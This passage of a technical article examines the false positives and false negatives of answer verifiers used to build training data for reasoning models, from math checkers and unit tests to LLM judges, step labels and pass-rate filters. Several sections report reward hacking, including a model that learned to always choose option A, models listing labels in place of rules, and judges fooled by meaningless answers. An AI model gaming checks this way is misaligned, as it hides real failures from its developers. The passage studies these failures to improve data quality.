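At least 98 per cent of the answers that these checkers accepted were correct. The simplest of the three rejected an average of 14 per cent of correct answers on mathematics, which is the paper's headline figure for rule-based checkers. The other two rejected 7 or 8 per cent. The checkers rejected a larger share of correct answers from strong reasoning models than from weaker ones, apparently because strong models solve harder problems, whose answers take more complicated forms.

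A checker's settings also affect which answers it accepts. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which researchers rewrote reference answers in mathematically identical forms and ran four configurations of common checkers on them. The strictest configuration accepted 53.8 per cent of the rewrites and the most lenient 95.2 per cent. In one configuration, white space and punctuation caused nearly all the failures on inputs it was supposed to handle. One checker also wrongly accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or larger, presumably because its numerical tolerance grew with the size of the number. Developers who report only that they used Math-Verify therefore leave out much of what determines the labels.

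The near-perfect precision of rule-based checkers also seems to hold only for fairly simple answers. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) tested Math-Verify on answers such as matrices, intervals and piecewise functions. It rejected $-4in$ where the reference had $-4n\mathrm{i}$, and a product indexed by $m$ where the reference used $n$. People settled 168 cases in which Math-Verify and OpenAI's model o3 disagreed, and Math-Verify was right in 6 per cent of them. This is not its general accuracy, because the set leaves out every case on which the two agreed. But the precision and recall in the paper imply that Math-Verify had accepted 93 of the 168 answers, 88 of them wrongly.

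### Running code against tests

Unit tests cover only a handful of inputs, so a program can pass them all and still be wrong on others. Suppose a model writes a program to identify leap years, and the program returns "true" whenever the year is divisible by four. It passes tests for 2023 (false), 2024 (true) and 2000 (true), but fails a test for 1900, which was not a leap year because century years must be divisible by 400. If the suite contains only the first three tests, the program is a false positive.

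MBPP, a standard set of basic Python problems that Plesner and colleagues used for training, usually has three tests per problem. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the original MBPP tests accepted 15.3 per cent of a model's programs that a larger suite rejected. On inspection, only about half of those programs were wrong, so the larger suite had also rejected correct programs. Using eighty times as many tests for HumanEval, another set of Python problems, lowered models' measured pass rates by as much as 19 to 29 per cent.

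Larger software tasks have the same weakness. An automated attacker searched for bad solutions to tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, and found a known-incorrect patch that passed the tests on 28.5 per cent of them. This figure measures how many test suites have gaps, not the false positive rate on ordinary samples, because a model that isn't searching for such patches will produce them less often.

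Adding tests does not always improve a test suite. When language models wrote tests to fill these gaps, 61.9 per cent of the tests were defective and rejected the reference patch. A developer can easily catch such errors by running the tests on the reference patch first. Missing tests are harder to find because the test results don't reveal them.

### Checker programs for instructions

A program can easily check whether a response follows some instructions, such as "answer in fewer than fifty words" or "use exactly three bullet points". Writing a program by hand for each of many thousands of instructions would take too long, so developers have language models write them. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* describes fine-tuning data for which models generate the instructions, the verification code and unit tests for that code. It cites *Self-play with Execution Feedback* (Dong, Lu and colleagues,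 2024), which introduced the method as AutoIF.

In AutoIF, a model starts from a small set of handwritten instructions and produces more. It writes several checker programs and test cases for each instruction. Each test case is a sample response paired with the verdict it should get. The pipeline runs every program on every test case, then keeps the programs that agree with most of the test cases and the test cases that agree with most of the programs. A model translates each surviving program back into an instruction, and the pipeline drops the program if that instruction contradicts the original. The model under training then answers queries with the original instruction attached, and the programs sort its responses by whether they pass.

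For the instruction "use exactly three bullet points", suppose one program counts only lines that begin with a hyphen, and two others also count lines that begin with an asterisk. A test case with three asterisk lines and the verdict "accept" agrees with two of the three programs, so it is kept and counts against the first program. The check works because the programs and test cases don't all share the same mistake. If the model writes all of them to recognize only hyphens, they will all agree, and every correct response with asterisks will end up among the rejected answers.

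Shared mistakes of this kind are probably common. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that used nine leading language models as judges and found that their errors overlapped so much that the panel was worth about two independent votes. Programs and tests from a single model are unlikely to be more independent than that. People reading even a few dozen instructions alongside the matching programs would catch errors that cross-validation cannot.

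A checker program also tests only the part of the request that someone turned into code. For example, a program that checks for three bullet points will accept three bullet points of nonsense. This is less of a problem for preference pairs when the two answers are similar in other respects, which a developer has to arrange.

### Comparison by a language model

For a language model, comparing an answer with a reference is much easier than judging it without one, because the model doesn't have to solve the problem. Unlike most rule-based checkers, the model can also take the question into account. According to *AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026), if the reference is $1 + \pi$, then $1 + 3.14$ is wrong in an exact computation but can be acceptable in an applied problem that expects rounding. A rule that compares only the two expressions would therefore misjudge one of these cases.

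Zhao and colleagues compared verifiers on four benchmarks of answers with known labels. The table gives each verifier's accuracy in per cent. CompassVerifier is a model fine-tuned to verify answers, and GPT-5.4-Mini is a general model run with the benchmarks' own prompts.

| Verifier | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard | SCI-VerifyBench | VerifierBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 50.6 | 70.8 | 46.7 | 61.5 |
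| Math-Verify | 67.0 | 76.0 | 60.3 | 59.9 |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 92.6 | 87.9 | 86.2 | 90.8 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 96.3 | 90.3 | 86.8 | 90.8 |
| AutoVerifier | 96.8 | 92.4 | 89.9 | 93.1 |

Accuracy combines the two kinds of error, which can be misleading, as the first row shows. Exact match scores much higher on the hard version of VerifyBench than on the ordinary one, presumably because it rejects almost every answer and more of the answers in the hard version are wrong.

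AutoVerifier combines rules with a model. Its developers ran it on 5,000 labelled examples, grouped its recurring mistakes and turned each group into a written rule. They turned the rules that were precise enough into small programs that accept, reject or abstain, and kept a program only if it caused no new errors on those examples. When all the programs abstain, GPT-5.4-Mini decides, using a prompt that includes the remaining rules. The programs added 1.8 points of average accuracy and avoided about a third of the calls to the model. They are also easier to inspect than a fine-tuned verifier, whose criteria are encoded in its parameters.

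Checkers often accept wrong answers and reject correct ones at very different rates. On 500 problems from MATH, one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey found that a language model accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong answers and rejected 16.2 per cent of correct ones, while a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4 per cent of correct ones. Models tend to accept too many answers, but in another study AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, accepted only 2 per cent of wrong answers and rejected 39.2 per cent of correct ones.

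Since rule-based checkers are rarely wrong when they accept a simple answer, Huang and colleagues used a model to check only the answers that Math-Verify had rejected. The benefit depended on the model. On Skywork-OR1, the hardest of their mathematics sets, Math-Verify alone had a recall of 87.7 per cent and a precision of 98.8 per cent. Adding a general 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model raised recall to 90.3 per cent but cut precision to 95.4 per cent. Adding general-verifier, a model of the same size trained to check answers, raised recall to 97.6 per cent and kept precision at 98.0 per cent.

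That result does not hold for every kind of answer. On the 168 disputed cases that Aggarwal and colleagues collected, general-verifier's verdicts matched people's 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for Qwen3-4B and 95 per cent for GPT-OSS-120B, both general-purpose models. They also found inconsistent verdicts, where a model marked answer 1 as equal to answer 2, and 2 as equal to 3, but not 1 as equal to 3.

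A developer who prepares data in advance can also leave disputed cases, such as an answer that the rules reject and the model accepts, out of both halves of a preference pair. This reduces the amount of data, but the only errors left are those that both checks make.

Model judges can also be induced to accept answers with no content, such as stray symbols or meaningless text, and ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal this weakness. Huang and colleagues found it in most of the verifiers they tested that write out reasoning before the verdict, including large ones, though the rates varied widely. Models that output only a verdict were much more resistant. The weakness matters mainly in online training, because such answers are rare among samples from a normal model and a simple filter for empty or unparseable answers removes most of them before they reach the judge.

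### Correct answers from faulty reasoning

A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. Every check described so far would accept the answer, although the method gives the wrong result for almost any other fraction.

A correct answer is weaker evidence of sound reasoning when the question has few possible answers. A model that guesses on a true-or-false question is right half the time, and sampling more answers gives the developer more lucky guesses to accept. The Qwen team's fine-tuning data for logical reasoning included 70,000 new queries, some of them true-or-false or multiple-choice questions. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* mentions a filter for flawed reasoning as well as wrong answers, but does not explain how the team recognised the flaws.

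A model rewarded for correct answers can learn to choose them without relying on its reasoning. In a controlled experiment, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, turned school mathematics problems into questions with four options and always put the correct one at A. They trained models online, with rewards for the right format and the right letter. Although every label was correct, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model then chose A 99 per cent of the time on test questions with shuffled options and scored 26 per cent, about chance.

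Some of the models could still do the mathematics. The 3-billion-parameter version often worked out the correct number and then picked A anyway. A program that extracted the last number from the reasoning found this on 19 per cent of test questions, and a model judge found it on 66 per cent. The true rate is therefore quite uncertain, but both figures are well above the 0 and 6 per cent measured after training with shuffled options. The 14-billion-parameter model mostly did not use the shortcut. A competent developer would not put every correct answer at A, and shuffling the options removes this flaw. Less obvious regularities in a dataset are harder to find, and an answer check will reward a model for using them.

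A related failure occurs when the check covers only part of the task. On one benchmark in Gupta and Joshi's survey, models were supposed to infer a general rule from examples, but the checker tested only whether their output gave each example the right label. One model with this kind of training listed the labels instead of giving a rule on up to 74 per cent of the hard tasks.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, had models write proofs in a very simple formal language that lets a program check every line and locate the first real error. They contrast the 6 per cent that OpenAI's o4-mini scored on one of their proof-writing tasks with its reported 99.5 per cent on AIME 2025, a competition with numerical answers. The tasks are too different for this gap to show that the model's competition solutions were unsound.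 Another finding is more useful for preparing data. Models often wrote proofs with logical errors that they recognised and rejected when they saw the same inference on its own. A model may therefore be able to find mistakes in solutions even if it makes the same mistakes when writing its own.

### Labels for individual steps

A process reward model scores each step of a solution. Developers need labels for these steps to train such a model or to filter solutions directly. People can label the steps, but this is slow and expensive, and they make mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20 per cent of the labels in PRM800K, a well-known set of human step labels, are wrong.

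A cheaper method estimates the labels from final answers. The developer cuts a solution off after step $t$, has a model continue from there $K$ times, and checks each final answer against the reference. The estimate for the step is the share of continuations that succeed:

$$\hat{q}_t = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} v_k,$$

where $v_k$ is 1 if the verifier accepts the $k$-th continuation and 0 otherwise. Some developers use this share as a score. Others label a step as correct if at least one continuation succeeds. No person has to read anything, though a solution of ten steps with eight continuations each requires eighty further samples.

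However, $\hat{q}_t$ measures how likely this model is to reach the right answer from here, not whether the step is valid. Suppose the problem is $17 \times 24$. The first step correctly gives $17 \times 20 = 340$, and the second wrongly gives $17 \times 4 = 78$. Most continuations add the two and get 418. But if one of the eight replaces 78 with 68 and gets 408, the at-least-one rule labels the wrong step as correct.

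The opposite error occurs on hard problems. If a step is valid but the model solves the problem from there only one time in ten, all eight continuations fail with probability $0.9^8$, or 43 per cent, and the rule labels the step as wrong. More continuations make this error less likely but the first error more likely, because they give the model more chances to recover from a bad step. And since only the final answers are checked, a continuation that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning also counts in favour of the step before it.

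The Qwen team compared three sources of step labels in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025). Process reward models trained on continuation estimates were generally worse at verifying steps, and generalised less well, than those trained on a language-model judge's verdicts or human labels. The researchers attribute this to the method's reliance on a model to complete the solution, because that model's success or failure is a poor guide to whether the current step is right. They recommend keeping a solution in the training data only if the continuation estimates and a language-model judge agree on where the error is.

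Developers can easily miss that a process reward model tolerates flawed steps, because they commonly test it by having it choose the best of several solutions and counting correct final answers. Solutions with correct answers but flawed steps count as successes, which inflates the model's score. Measuring step-level judgement requires solutions in which someone has marked the first error.

Better labels do not remove the scorer's own weaknesses. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers trained a policy model against a process reward model and then rephrased the policy model's responses. The rephrasing removed 43 per cent of the gain in reward, which shows that much of the gain had come from wording.

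### Proofs and questions without a stored answer

In a proof, the conclusion is known from the start, so there is no final answer to match. In formal languages such as Lean, a small program called the kernel instead checks that every step follows. A proof that passes establishes the formal statement, but the kernel cannot check whether that statement means the same as the original problem. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five formal benchmarks that produced 4,833 findings, including statements that were trivially true and others that nobody could prove. If a model translates ordinary mathematics into Lean, its translation errors become verifier errors. In one system that translated answers and then proved them, 84.5 per cent of the accepted answers were correct.

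Other questions have an answer that nobody has written down. A developer can sample several answers from a model and treat the most common one as the reference. Aggarwal and colleagues did this for newly generated graduate-level problems. GPT-OSS-120B answered each problem eight times, and they kept the problem only if at least five answers agreed. Together with earlier filters, this left 248,748 of 382,920 problems. But a model can give the same wrong answer repeatedly. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the majority answer was wrong on 26 per cent of MATH problems and 73 per cent of AIME 2024 problems. The method is therefore least reliable on the hardest problems, where new training data would be most useful.

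A request for an essay or advice may have no single correct answer. A developer can split the request into criteria and have a model judge each one, but both the criteria and the verdicts may be wrong. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-stage training recipe that Amazon researchers designed with this in mind. Mathematics and code came early because their checks are hard to exploit. Open-ended quality, which the researchers could only score with a preference judge, came last so that the model spent as little time as possible training against the reward that was easiest to game.

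## Choosing which sampled answers to train on

After a verifier has labelled the sampled answers, the developer chooses which to keep. Most developers drop questions that the model always or never solves, and some also filter by length. These choices determine how much the model can learn from the data. They also change the share of wrong labels, even if the verifier stays the same.

### One dataset from start to finish

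Lu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *PCL-Reasoner-V1.5*, set out each step in building an offline dataset for mathematics. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 666,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1-0528, a larger reasoning model. They then prepared data for a second stage of training:

1. Questions: they started from a public Nvidia collection in which DeepSeek-R1-0528 had attempted each problem eight times. They dropped problems that it had solved every time and problems whose answers averaged fewer than 32,000 tokens. This left 6,068 hard problems with reference answers.
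2. Sampling: the fine-tuned model wrote eight answers to each problem, 48,544 in all.
3. Checking: Qwen3-32B compared each answer with the reference and labelled it 1 (correct) or −1 (incorrect).
4. Uniform results: they dropped every problem whose eight answers all had the same label.
5. Length: they dropped correct answers of more than 48,000 tokens, so that the model would not learn to prefer length for its own sake.

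The final dataset has 14,512 correct and 15,703 incorrect answers, together 62 per cent of the answers the model had written. The fine-tuned model therefore passed at least 48 per cent of its attempts at the problems that remained after step 4. Lu and colleagues don't report how many answers each filter removed or how often Qwen3-32B's verdicts were wrong.

The loss uses single answers instead of pairs:

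$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i R_i\, \bar p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i), \qquad \bar p_\theta(y \mid x) = \Big(\prod_{t=1}^{|y|} p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big)^{1/|y|}.$$

Here $R_i$ is the label, $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $\bar p_\theta$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives those tokens. Training lowers the loss by raising this mean for correct answers and lowering it for incorrect ones. Using the mean avoids extremely small numbers. If every token has a probability of 0.9, the probability of a whole 30,000-token answer is practically zero, but the geometric mean is still 0.9. The mean also divides each answer's influence among its tokens, so a token in a 40,000-token answer counts about half as much as one in a 20,000-token answer. Unlike DPO's loss, this one has no reference model to limit drift. The researchers trained for 800 steps of 128 answers each,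 about 3.4 passes through the data, at a low learning rate.

The model's accuracy rose from 85.7 to 90.9 per cent on the AIME 2024 competition and from 84.2 to 85.6 on AIME 2025. Each test has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points, and the gains amount to about one and a half problems on the first test and less than half a problem on the second. The researchers averaged 32 attempts at each problem, which reduces sampling noise but doesn't make up for the small number of problems. Even so, sampling alone could give each difference a standard error as high as 1.6 points, more than the 1.4-point gain on AIME 2025. There is also no comparison run without the filters, so we can't tell from the scores which selection steps helped.

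The length filter removes correct answers of more than 48,000 tokens but keeps incorrect ones. Every remaining answer above that length therefore has a negative label, and the model can learn to avoid long answers regardless of their reasoning. Some of the long incorrect answers may also have hit a length limit. Their labels would then reflect the limit rather than the mathematics, which Gupta and Joshi list as a source of noise in training.

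Even so, the model's answers grew 36 per cent longer on AIME 2024 and 53 per cent longer on AIME 2025. Lu and colleagues interpret this as more deliberate reasoning, but their selection of questions may also explain it. They removed all answers longer than 32,000 tokens from the fine-tuning data, then chose second-stage questions whose answers averaged at least that length. The second stage was therefore the first to train the model to finish such long answers, and accuracy improved most on answers in that range.

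### How difficulty changes label quality

Let $a$ be the model's true success rate on a question, $f$ the verifier's false positive rate and $g$ its false negative rate. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an accepted answer is correct is

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{a(1-g)}{a(1-g) + (1-a)f}.$$

Suppose a verifier has a false positive rate of $f = 0.05$ and a false negative rate of $g = 0.10$. If the model solves a question half the time, the share of accepted answers that are correct is $0.45/0.475$, or about 95 per cent. If it solves the question 5 per cent of the time, the share is $0.045/0.0925$, or about 49 per cent. As a rule of thumb, about half the accepted answers are wrong when the model's success rate is as low as the verifier's false positive rate.

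Rejected answers follow the opposite pattern:

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{rejected}) = \frac{(1-a)(1-f)}{(1-a)(1-f) + ag}.$$

This gives about 90 per cent when the success rate is 50 per cent, and 99 per cent when it is 5 per cent.

Suppose the developer pairs a random accepted answer with a random rejected one. If the verifier's errors are independent, the probability that the pair is correctly ordered is the probability that the accepted answer is right times the probability that the rejected one is wrong. This is $0.947 \times 0.905$, or 86 per cent, on the medium question, and $0.486 \times 0.994$, or 48 per cent, on the hard one. The table gives the percentage of pairs of each kind.

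| True success rate | Correctly ordered | Both correct | Both wrong | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48.4 | 0.3 | 51.1 | 0.3 |
| 20 | 79.7 | 2.1 | 17.7 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 85.7 | 9.0 | 4.8 | 0.5 |
| 80 | 69.4 | 29.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 95 | 33.2 | 66.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Nearly all the faulty pairs contain two wrong answers or two correct ones. A reversed pair, in which the chosen answer is wrong and the rejected one is correct, requires two verifier errors. The ratio of reversed to correctly ordered pairs is $fg/((1-f)(1-g))$, or 1 to 171, at every success rate.

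A pair of wrong answers contains no information about correctness, but it still trains the model towards whatever else distinguishes the chosen answer, such as length or layout. Easy questions cause a similar problem. If the model solves a question 95 per cent of the time, two-thirds of the pairs contain two correct answers, and training makes one of them less likely.

These figures depend heavily on the false positive rate. Rule-based checkers rarely accept a wrong answer when the answers are simple. With a false positive rate of 0.5 per cent, about 90 per cent, rather than 49 per cent, of the accepted answers to the 5 per cent question would be correct.

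Real error rates also vary with difficulty. *Variation in Verification* (2025) finds that model verifiers are less likely to accept correct answers on harder problems, but that difficulty has no consistent effect on how often they reject wrong ones. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a verifier without reference answers rejected 0.6 per cent of correct answers in the easiest quarter of problems and 49 per cent in the hardest. On the question where 5 per cent of sampled answers are correct, a false negative rate that high would cut the share of accepted answers that are correct from 49 to 35 per cent.

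The assumption of independent errors is the least realistic. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 between a verifier's failures on eight answers to the same question, although the question's difficulty may explain part of it. In the extreme case, the reference answer is wrong and the verifier accepts only answers that repeat the mistake. Reversed pairs can then be common on that question even if they are rare across the dataset.

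### More attempts bring in harder questions

If a model answers a hard question only twice, both answers will usually fail, leaving no pair of a passing and a failing answer to train on. With sixteen attempts, at least one is much more likely to pass. Sampling more answers therefore adds hard questions to the dataset, whose accepted answers are the least reliable.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, let models keep trying until a program passed the tests in HumanEval, then ran a larger test suite on it. The share of accepted programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts allowed. Although each attempt was independent of the ones before it, the models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, so most of the later successes came from hard tasks. Assuming a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does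 good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in one comparison. The share of wrong programs rose steeply for Llama-3.1-70B but only gradually for the Code Llama models, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) apply this argument to preference pairs. Their baseline method samples $N$ answers to each question, pairs an accepted answer with a rejected one and trains with DPO. It repeats this for four rounds of 40,000 questions each. They make two mathematical claims about what happens as $N$ grows.

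The first concerns questions that yield an accepted answer only at the $N$-th attempt, so that the observed pass rate is $1/N$. Assume that the verifier accepts every correct answer and a fixed share $\epsilon$ of wrong ones. If $1/N$ is at least $\epsilon$, the estimated true success rate $\hat a$ and the estimated probability $\Psi$ that the accepted answer is a false positive are

$$\hat a = \frac{1/N - \epsilon}{1 - \epsilon}, \qquad \Psi = N\epsilon\,(1 - \hat a).$$

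With $\epsilon = 0.05$, the probability is 5 per cent for $N = 2$, 16 per cent for $N = 4$, 37 per cent for $N = 8$ and 79 per cent for $N = 16$. These estimates are crude because they treat one success in sixteen as an exact measurement. But Rao and colleagues prove that the expected probability rises with $N$ if all success rates are assumed equally likely at the start.

The second claim holds even with a perfect verifier. If the model solves a question with probability $a$ and training is to raise this to $\eta$, then the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new model's distribution of answers is from the old one's, must be at least

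$$\eta \log\frac{\eta}{a} + (1-\eta)\log\frac{1-\eta}{1-a}.$$

With $a = 1/N$, this minimum grows roughly in proportion to $\log N$. For a target of $\eta = 0.5$, the minimum is 0 at $N = 2$, 0.14 at $N = 4$, 0.41 at $N = 8$ and 0.73 at $N = 16$.

This is correct, but a weaker argument against sampling many answers than it seems. The drawback comes from the difficulty of the question, so any method that raises the success rate from 1 in 16 to 1 in 2 has it, however the developer obtained the training answer. Rao and colleagues also measured the divergence of trained Llama models and found that it rose from 0.0031 with two samples to 0.0071 with sixteen. However, the sixteen-sample model had trained on about three times as many pairs, which could account for much of the increase.

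### The human audit

To test the first claim, Rao and colleagues had Qwen3-8B write up to eight answers to each question and checked them by answer matching. They sorted the questions by how many attempts it took to get both an accepted and a rejected answer. In the two harder groups, all the earlier attempts had failed. Three people with doctorates in mathematics reviewed 100 accepted answers from each group, without knowing which group an answer came from. Two language models judged 1,000 accepted answers from each group. The table shows the percentage that each reviewer considered false positives.

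| Reviewer | 2 attempts | 3–4 attempts | 5–8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 28.0 | 35.0 | 49.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 11.8 | 18.4 | 24.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 6.7 | 9.5 | 12.6 |

With 100 answers per group, each figure from the human review has a margin of error of nine or ten points. The difference between the first two groups could be due to chance, but the difference between the first and last is too large for that. Only one expert reviewed each answer, so nobody knows how often two experts would have agreed.

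The model judges were instructed to fail a correct answer if the reasoning doesn't support it, and the experts presumably applied the same standard, so these error rates don't count only wrong final answers. One question asks for $1/b$, where $b$ is the decimal part of $\sqrt{2}$, and the reference answer is $\sqrt{2}+1$, about 2.414. One accepted response calculates 2.42, produces a string of unrelated words, and ends with 2.414. The labels are better than the audit suggests for a developer who cares only about final answers, but more than a quarter of the accepted answers are bad examples for teaching reasoning, even in the easiest group.

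An earlier study with human reviewers supports the trend. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that the share of Qwen2.5-Math-72B's correct answers that had flawed reasoning rose with the difficulty of the test. GPT-4o and two open models were poor at detecting the flaws. In Rao and colleagues' audit, the two model judges reported flaw rates roughly a half and a quarter of those found by humans, so a developer who relied on them to estimate label quality would have greatly overestimated it. Both judges are now old, and stronger ones may miss fewer flaws.

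### Repairing failed answers

Rao and colleagues propose PACE (Proximal Alignment via Corrective Exploration) as an alternative to sampling more answers. The model answers each question twice. If both answers are correct, PACE drops the question. If only one is correct, the two answers form an ordinary preference pair. If both are wrong, the model receives one of its failed attempts and the reference answer, and writes a corrected solution. PACE then removes the final answer from this solution and asks the model to complete the remaining reasoning. If the model reaches the reference answer, the corrected solution becomes the chosen answer, and the failed attempt to which the model assigns the higher probability becomes the rejected one.

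The last check guards against solutions that merely justify a known result. It can fail, because the model has seen the reference answer and may have worked it into the reasoning, where the model can easily find it again.

The next table gives average accuracy in per cent on five mathematics tests after four rounds of training. Each result is the mean of three runs, with standard deviations of up to 0.8 points.

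| Model | Before training | 2 samples | 4 samples | 8 samples | 16 samples | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.9 | 21.7 | 21.1 | 20.6 | 20.7 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.2 | 56.7 | 57.5 | 57.3 | 57.8 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.6 | 56.7 | 56.5 | 56.9 | 56.9 | 57.6 |

For Llama, sixteen samples gave a worse result than two, despite producing three times as many pairs. Sixteen samples gave the best result for Qwen3-4B, while the number of samples made almost no difference for Qwen3-8B. PACE is about as accurate as the best alternative for each model and four to five times faster than drawing sixteen samples. Its saving in computing time is therefore better established than any gain in accuracy.

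Three further results weaken the case against large samples. When Rao and colleagues trained Llama on exactly 5,000 pairs in each condition, accuracy was 21.3 per cent with two or four samples, 21.4 with eight or sixteen, and 21.9 with PACE. Their text describes a decline at sixteen, but their reported accuracies show none. After a single round of training on Llama, sixteen samples beat PACE by 21.5 to 19.8 per cent, and PACE took the lead only in later rounds. The single-round result is the one that applies to a developer who builds one dataset and trains on it once. In one test with Qwen3-0.6B answering without extended reasoning, accuracy rose steadily from 33.7 per cent with two samples to 36.3 with sixteen, while PACE reached 34.1.

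The ablations, in which the researchers changed one part of PACE at a time, show that a careless repair is worse than none. All of them used Llama, which scored 22.2 per cent with the full method and 21.7 with two samples and no repair:

- If the model received the reference answer but not its failed attempt, accuracy fell to 18.0.
- If the rejected answer was a random one and not the failed attempt, it fell to 19.8.
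- Without the final check on the reasoning, it fell to 21.0.
- If the model only imitated the corrected solutions, with no rejected answers, it fell to 11.0, well below the score before training.

The repair itself added half a point, which is no more than the standard deviation between runs. Corrected solutions also closely resemble the failed attempts they are paired with, and DPO can work poorly on such pairs.

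### Corrupted references

Rao and colleagues also tested the effect of wrong references by replacing 20 per cent of Llama's reference answers with 0. With sixteen samples, the model found an answer that matched a corrupted reference 28.1 per cent of the time, compared with 4.3 per cent with two samples and 4.9 per cent with PACE. This is what their first claim predicts, since more attempts give the model more chances to match a wrong reference.

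Training with two samples matched the fewest corrupted references but ended with the lowest accuracy, which fell from 20.0 per cent after the first round to 12.7 after the fourth. Training with sixteen matched the most, and accuracy slipped from 19.5 to 19.1 after peaking at 20.8 in the third round. With PACE, accuracy rose steadily from 18.3 to 20.4, finishing only 1.3 points above training with sixteen samples.

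The researchers attribute the collapse with two samples to a shortage of training pairs. This explanation is hard to accept because the corruption reduced the number of pairs by only 12 per cent, from 4,221 to 3,722, and two samples had worked well without corruption. Real reference errors are also more varied than a row of zeros. A plausible wrong reference, such as a result with the wrong sign, would be easier for a model to match and harder for PACE's final check to catch.

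### What pass-rate filters miss

Dropping questions that a model always solves or always fails saves computing time, but the gain in accuracy is often small. *Learning-Zone Energy* (2026) compared filters applied before online training on mathematics. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, removing the questions it always failed raised average accuracy from 32.6 to 34.1 per cent, and removing those it always solved raised it to 34.9. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the same filters lowered accuracy slightly, from 47.5 per cent to 46.5 and 47.1 respectively. The paper attributes the limited gains to the filters being based on what the model could do at the start, which goes out of date as the model changes during training.

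Harder problems are not always better within the remaining range. *MiroMind-M1* (2025), a paper on a mathematics model, reports that including fairly easy problems, with a pass rate of 0.8, was useful. It warns that concentrating on hard problems may draw the model away from reasoning that already works.

A pass-rate filter also does not show why an answer failed. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited SWE-Gym, a collection of software bugs with hidden tests that determine whether a model's fix passes. They counted a test as flawed only if it rejected a reasonable alternative fix when they ran the test. In their sample of the original tasks, 74 per cent of the tasks that a 9-billion-parameter model never solved in eight attempts had a flawed test, compared with 20 per cent of those it sometimes solved.

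Dropping the unsolved tasks therefore removes many flawed ones, but these barely affected training, because all their answers received the same label. The filter keeps the flawed tasks that the model sometimes solved, and these do affect training. In one, the bug report asked for a warning message but didn't specify the wording. All eight sampled fixes added a warning, and the two that passed had reproduced the original developers' sentence. Four others failed only because they worded it differently, so training on such a task teaches the model to recall the original text.

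Zhang and colleagues trained the model online on each version of the data and measured the average gain on two benchmarks. The model gained 1.4 points from the original tasks, 0.9 from a version without the unsolved tasks, and 3.9 from an audited set of the same size and difficulty as the original. Results varied too much between runs to tell the first two gains apart.

Their audit also found that, contrary to the Bayes calculation, wrong fixes made up 19 to 36 per cent of accepted fixes at every pass rate, including on tasks where every fix passed. If all eight fixes for a task pass and a quarter of them are wrong, the tests have caught none of the wrong ones, so the false positive rate on that task is 100 per cent rather than the assumed 5 per cent. A minimum pass rate doesn't protect against such gaps in the tests.

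The same can happen in mathematics. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, collected 32 questions that a 4-billion-parameter model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but always with unsound reasoning. In some solutions the model checked a few cases and declared a general rule, and in others it jumped to the right result without deriving it. When the model had to answer questions with such jumps without reasoning, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely guesses 83 per cent of the time, which suggests that it had often memorised the answer. More samples from this model, however many, would be unlikely to fix the labels. A stronger model could supply better solutions, although the smaller model would rarely write such solutions itself. GPT-5 answered 29 of the 32 questions correctly, with unsound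 reasoning in only four cases.

### Setting the limits

A developer can use the verifier's error rates to set limits on question difficulty. Suppose at least 80 per cent of accepted answers should be correct and at least 80 per cent of rejected answers should be wrong. If the verifier has a false positive rate of 5 per cent and a false negative rate of 10 per cent, the model's true success rate must be between 18 and 70 per cent, which corresponds to an observed pass rate of about 20 to 65 per cent. If the false positive rate is only 0.5 per cent, the lower limit on the true success rate drops to about 2 per cent, while the upper limit hardly changes. A developer with a more precise verifier can therefore use much harder questions, so no single range of pass rates suits every dataset.

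The number of samples determines how well the developer can apply these limits. The table shows how often, in per cent, two questions would enter the dataset under three rules, with the same verifier (5 and 10 per cent). The model solves one question 5 per cent of the time and the other half the time.

| Rule | Hard question (5 per cent) | Medium question (50 per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 samples, one accepted | 17 | 50 |
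| 16 samples, at least one accepted and one rejected | 79 | nearly 100 |
| 16 samples, 4 to 10 accepted | 5 | 91 |

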